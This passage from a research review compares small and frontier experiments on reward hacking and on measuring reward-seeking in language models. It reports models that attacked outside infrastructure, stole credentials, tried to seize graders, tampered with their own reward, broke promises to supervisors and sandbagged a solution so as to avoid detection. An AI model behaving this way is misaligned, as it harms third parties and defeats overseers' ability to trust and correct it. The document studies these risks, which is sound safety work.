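The designs support a few conclusions within each study. In Olmo 32B and in the document-trained Llama, learning to hack raised misalignment scores more than the control did. In Llama, the score depended on the wording of the training prompt, even though the models learned the same hacks. It also depended on whether the model had been trained on the documents, both before and after it learned to hack.

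Comparisons between the studies are much weaker, because the runs with two or three exploits also had descriptions or documents, and the runs with many exploits had neither. Golechha and colleagues suggested that a wider variety of exploits might produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider variety and found less misalignment, but they also changed the models and removed the descriptions, so their result does not test the suggestion.

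GPT-OSS-120B is the only model in both of those studies, and its results nearly agree. Its misalignment barely rose in the reproduction's prompted runs, fell when it also had the documents, and stayed near zero in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from Olmo, which only the reproduction used. Olmo had less training than GPT-OSS before the experiments, so the difference between the two models could come from the model family or from that earlier training.

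Model family may also affect how hacking spreads. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS carried hacking over to new exploits far more readily than Qwen3 did. Hacking could therefore spread easily in GPT-OSS while other misconduct does not, which would make GPT-OSS a poor guide to how either spreads in other families.

The choice of tests explains some of the differences. Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption produced most of the increase in the reproduction, and Khursheed and colleagues used neither, so they could have missed a similar increase. The choice of tests cannot explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result, since they ran the same tests as Anthropic.

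The effect of knowing about the exploits beforehand is still unclear. None of the four studies taught the same model to hack with and without that knowledge and compared its misconduct in the two cases. Even the Llama runs without documents had a prompt that described each exploit and called it a reward hack.

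## How far small experiments stand in for frontier training

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps on a single kind of task. Frontier developers train much larger models for much longer, on many kinds of task at once. Three parts of a small experiment's result could each hold in frontier training even if the others don't: the mechanism (a model learns an exploit because the verifier rewards it), the numbers (such as hacking becoming dominant by step 100), and the consequences (how the model behaves in other settings once it has learned to hack).

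### Two experiments in Anthropic's own environments

The closest comparisons come from Anthropic, which has twice trained models in hackable environments of the kind it uses for its commercial models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about some exploits, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained them on coding tasks. According to Golechha and colleagues, who rebuilt the experiment, the models that discovered the hacks later misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. This is evidence that reward hacking in a developer's real training environments can lead to broader misbehavior. It is weak evidence about whether models would discover exploits unaided, because the researchers supplied them.

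Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, used a set-up closer to an ordinary run. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible proxy for what a real run might look like if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking.

After Hacker-Opus learned to hack, the researchers placed it in simulations of recent security incidents. In one, they told it that it had access to the real internet and was not permitted to target anything outside the evaluation. It attacked another organisation's infrastructure even after describing it as real. In another, it stole credentials, moved through a cluster of computers, tried to fetch the answer key from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and tried to take over the grader. A third simulation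 contained notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked the site anyway to get the answer key.

The model also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would raise the score. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

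These results agree with the open-weight experiments more than the list of attacks suggests. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained models on many hackable environments, and the models' misconduct scores stayed near zero. Most of those scores came from tests where the model had nothing to gain from misconduct, and Hacker-Opus also looked aligned in such tests. Nobody has reported what Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS model would do in a simulated network with an answer key to steal, and a low score on Frame Colleague or Monitor Disruption does not predict its behavior there.

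MacDiarmid and colleagues' result fits less well, since their models misbehaved in unrelated tests. This may be because the researchers taught their models the exploits beforehand, whereas Hacker-Opus presumably learned them from the environments, as its run was meant to resemble an ordinary one. Similarly, in the open-weight studies, unrewarded misconduct rose in some models that had read about the exploits but hardly at all in models that had not. The two Anthropic experiments also differ in their models, environments and tests, so this explanation is only a hypothesis worth testing.

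The starting checkpoint of Hacker-Opus never carried out an unauthorised attack, so something in the later training caused the attacks, but this comparison doesn't establish whether the loopholes were responsible. Long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks could make a model more persistent even if every verifier were sound, and a persistent model might be more likely to leave its sandbox. Training a second copy for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two explanations. The researchers conclude only that reward hacking in training is "a plausible risk factor" behind the recent incidents.

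### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Hacker-Opus behaved differently depending on whether it could see a grader, which a hack rate would not show. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high score and acts accordingly. An old boat-racing program that spun in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward, so it could not seek it. Another model might consider hard-coding the expected outputs and decide against it only because a grader would probably notice. That model seeks reward without hacking it, and may behave differently once it believes no grader is watching.

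Reward-seeking is hard to detect because an honest model and a competent reward-seeker write the same code whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

They make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on synthetic documents. One copy reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If the copies mostly follow users, the first will write more loops and the second more comprehensions. If they follow the grader, the pattern reverses. The measure is

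gap = logit(rate in the first copy) − logit(rate in the second copy)

where the rate is the share of programs that use comprehensions and logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposite wishes because, when early versions described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve such an odd instruction or recognise it as a test.

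To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify whom each version was trained to please. It worked for all three on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, partly because the original GPT-OSS already favoured the grader.

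They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. The documents covered three matters of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, a control that should matter little to a programmer. Testing six pairs of authorities on three styles in two directions required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more over each of the other authorities, while the gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two, one of which consisted of realistic programming exercises.

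The researchers also tested a more serious conflict, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading each set of documents.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
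|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar contrast. The early checkpoint's figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below its starting rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty lowered the rate, regardless of which party wanted honesty.

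The study is strong evidence that this model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. It is weaker evidence that loopholes caused this change, because all four checkpoints come from one run and no second o3 was trained for as long with only sound verifiers. Reinforcement learning might encourage attention to graders even when a model can score well only by doing the task.

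Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, a non-profit group, had trained to hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Both models were more reward-seeking after learning to hack, but by very different amounts.

### The attempt with Olmo 3

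Olmo 3 is a natural choice for repeating the o3 study because its developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project on the AI safety training course ARENA, repeated the study with broadly the same method. It fine-tuned different checkpoints on synthetic documents describing what the grader likes and what another authority likes, then compared the resulting models' responses. Unlike o3, Olmo 3 did not side with the grader more after reinforcement learning.

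One possible reason is that Olmo did not have enough reinforcement learning of the kind that produces reward-seeking. The effect grew over the course of o3's large commercial run, so a shorter run might stop before it appears. A related trait in Olmo does increase with longer training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares Olmo 3 32B with version 3.1, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. Remarks that it seemed to be in a test were about twice as common in the later model's output. This is a reason to repeat the reward-seeking measurement on version 3.1, although recognising a test is not the same as trying to please a grader.

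The starting checkpoint could also matter. In the same analysis, Olmo's remarks about being tested became more common during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during a later stage that trained on preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Earlier stages can therefore make a habit more or less common before reinforcement learning begins.

The method may instead work poorly on Olmo. It needs a model that recalls the documents while programming and connects "the grader" with whatever scores its work. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their environments. They expect more capable models to have a clearer concept of a grader. If so, the method would understate how reward-seeking a small model is. Kimi's small gap after training to hack is another reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model isn't reward-seeking.

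The fine-tuning method is a less likely explanation. The Olmo project trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, while Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's parameters. But Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps in GPT-OSS-120B, which they trained with adapters.

Running the method on Golechha and colleagues' published checkpoints would be a good way to choose between these explanations, because the checkpoints include Olmo models that learned to hack. If the method finds a large gap in those models, it works on Olmo, and the ordinary training probably did not make the model seek reward. If it finds no large gap, the original null result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary training.

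Another OpenAI finding has also replicated unevenly in open models. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness during reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on many alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO, but got much weaker results on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve. In both cases the effect was clearest in OpenAI's own models. GPT-OSS may therefore resemble OpenAI's internal models more closely than its size suggests, and may be a worse guide to other developers' models.

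### Ability and training length

Greater ability can make a model hack less or more. A model that can solve the task has less to gain from a loophole, as the runs on easy problems showed. But a stronger model can also find exploits that a weaker one would never produce, as Rajan's audit showed when a newer model wrote the patches. Developers also give stronger models harder tasks, so any drop in hacking that comes from being able to solve the task may not last.

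More capable models may also notice which tasks have loopholes. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's examination of Claude Fable 5, in which simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish more hackable environments from less hackable ones, and the distinction became stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which indicates that the model was using that representation. Recognising loopholes affects what share of hackable tasks is safe, because the model can exploit them without losing reward on the sound tasks. Small experiments in which the model hacks indiscriminately could therefore make a mixed training set look safer than it would be for a frontier model.

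Hacking is also harder to measure in more capable models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a case where the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A detector that flags implausibly good scores would miss this, so the measured hack rate could fall as models improve even if actual hacking does not decrease.

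Longer training should make hacking more likely because it gives rare exploits more chances to earn reward. If a model tries a certain exploit once in a million rollouts, a small run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each (51,200 in total) has about a 5% chance of producing it. A run of 50 million rollouts would produce it about 50 times, even if training never made it more common. A developer who checked only the small run would therefore almost always miss the exploit.

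The o3 checkpoints and the two Olmo versions both changed with continued training, so a test at the end of a short run is a poor substitute for several tests during a long one, even though not every exploit that appears will spread.

### Variety of tasks and memorised exploits

Many small experiments have one exploit that works on every problem, so the model can get reward by repeating a fixed piece of code without learning what a grader is. A frontier run has many environments with different verifiers, and an exploit learned in one may not work in the others.

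Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that one such trait, reward-seeking, is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning uses more varied tasks.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose that a run lasts 1,000 steps, and that each step in which a behaviour can earn reward raises the logarithm of its odds by 0.01. If the run uses a single environment, a trick specific to that environment and the general strategy of working out what the grader checks both get 1,000 steps of reinforcement. The odds of both grow about 22,000-fold, so if the general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer, it stays that much rarer.

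If the same 1,000 steps are divided equally among 80 environments, each specific trick gets 12.5 steps and its odds grow by about 13%. The general strategy still gets all 1,000 steps and overtakes the tricks at about step 700. With these numbers, four environments would be enough for it to overtake them before the run ends. The example assumes that the tricks do not carry over to other environments and that the general strategy is equally rewarding everywhere, which will rarely be exactly true.

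In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less often a model reasons about reward before training, the more varied its training has to be for such reasoning to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. A behaviour that looks negligible before training could therefore still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

A small training run with many types of exploit could show less hacking than a small run with few, while a long run with many types could show more reward-seeking than either. Variety should slow the spread of any single trick, and a short run can end before a general strategy replaces those tricks. The model also has to produce that strategy occasionally for training to reinforce it, and Qwen3-32B seldom used new exploits without being asked. These factors may explain why EleutherAI's Qwen models hardly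 learned to hack in environments with 26 types of exploit.

There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis about reward-seeking. Hacker-Opus and the o3 run both fit it, but each differs from the small experiments in many other ways. The obvious experiment is to train copies of one open model on 1, 5, 20 and 80 hackable environments for the same number of rollouts and apply Højmark and colleagues' test to each copy. It would also need copies trained on matched sound versions of those environments, because variety might increase attention to graders even when there are no loopholes.

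A related difference is that a small model may memorise a single piece of code. Its hacking should then disappear when the loophole changes, and the experiment will understate how far hacking can spread. This happened to the model that copied the answer from a problem's ID number. Wong and colleagues' small models learned something broader, since they still overwrote the test function after it was renamed, but the loophole was otherwise the same. Tests on entirely different exploits, like those EleutherAI used, are more informative.

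### Adapters and safety training

Many outside researchers train adapters to save memory, while a frontier developer can update every parameter. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 steps of adapter training, so adapters do not prevent hacking, though they might limit it by restricting how far the model can change. Whether they limit the wider consequences of hacking is unknown. Testing this would require running both adapter training and full training with the same environments, starting model and seeds. The learning rate would have to suit each kind of training, since the best rate for an adapter is often too high for full training.

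Safety training should reduce misconduct, but most experiments omit it or use a much simpler version than a developer would. For instance, the 87% rate of broken promises was measured on an o3 checkpoint with implanted beliefs and no safety training, so it does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Hacker-Opus likewise represents a run without Anthropic's usual precautions against hacking. Both experiments probably overstate how badly a finished product would behave.

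Anthropic has some evidence that such precautions help. In its review of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, it reports that behaviour has improved and hypothesises that updated reinforcement-learning environments and alignment training are the reason. Because both changed at once, it is hard to know how much each contributed. Khursheed and colleagues' character-training experiments suggest that the environments matter a good deal, because a rule against gaming evaluations did not stop their models from learning to hack when the coding environments rewarded it.

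Safety training may also teach a reward-seeking model what its graders disapprove of without changing its willingness to follow the graders' preferences. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If this is common, safety training will improve test scores more than it improves behaviour when the model expects no grader.

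### Why the numbers travel badly

Compared with small experiments, frontier training runs longer and uses models that are better at finding exploits, which should increase hacking. But those models are also better at solving tasks honestly and receive safety training, which should reduce it. Nobody has measured these influences well enough to estimate their net effect, so a frontier developer can't assume that hacking will take over at step 100, as it did in Qwen3-4B.

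Numbers don't carry over reliably even between small experiments. Wong and colleagues saw hacking in every run, although Lyu and colleagues' threshold for exposure would have ruled it out. SimHack's forecasts carried over from a smaller Qwen3 model to a larger one, but only with the same problems and loophole, and with the larger model's starting rates measured beforehand. A frontier developer could likewise measure how often its own model attempts each exploit instead of using the rate from a smaller one.

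The direction of a change is easier to predict than its size. Soubki and colleagues tracked features of a model's internal activity while GRPO trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way training would move it. The size and course of the change differed between features, partly because that correlation can change as the model learns. If a developer has to measure the correlation repeatedly within one small run, a single figure from another model is unlikely to be enough to predict the size of the change.

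### What each kind of run is good for

Small experiments are useful because researchers can repeat them and control the conditions. Wong and colleagues trained ten models on the easy problems, and four never learned to hack. A developer with only one large run might have seen one of those four results and concluded that the loophole was harmless. Researchers can also close the loophole, change the problems, or remove 190 examples from the training data, and observe what happens.

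Critics can fairly object that most of these experiments study planted exploits, so they can reveal only risks that the designers had already thought of or that are simple enough for a small model to find. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In Gray Swan's newer measurements, frontier models' cheating rates ranged from under 1% of runs on ordinary work to more than 60%.

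Experiments on large models also reveal gaps in alignment tests. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary alignment evaluations give little sign that Hacker-Opus is misaligned, even though it took part in every simulated attack. Similarly, Anthropic's pre-release audits of its own models did not reveal misalignment as severe as later security incidents did. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Most of the misconduct tests used on small models would also have missed this behaviour, since they give the model no score to maximize.

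Small experiments and frontier-scale ones are most useful when researchers pass findings between them. Golechha et al. and Hu et al. took three exploits from Anthropic's work and used them in experiments on open models, where they could vary the starting model and how it learned about the exploits. Exploits from Hacker-Opus would be a good next set to try, with its simulated networks as tests.

Frontier experiments could also include a matched control, like the small experiments. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, so it may already have repaired versions of some of the 80 environments it used for Hacker-Opus. Training a second copy of the model on those would cost far more than any experiment on an open model, but comparing even one such pair of models would help show how much of the attacking came from the loopholes.
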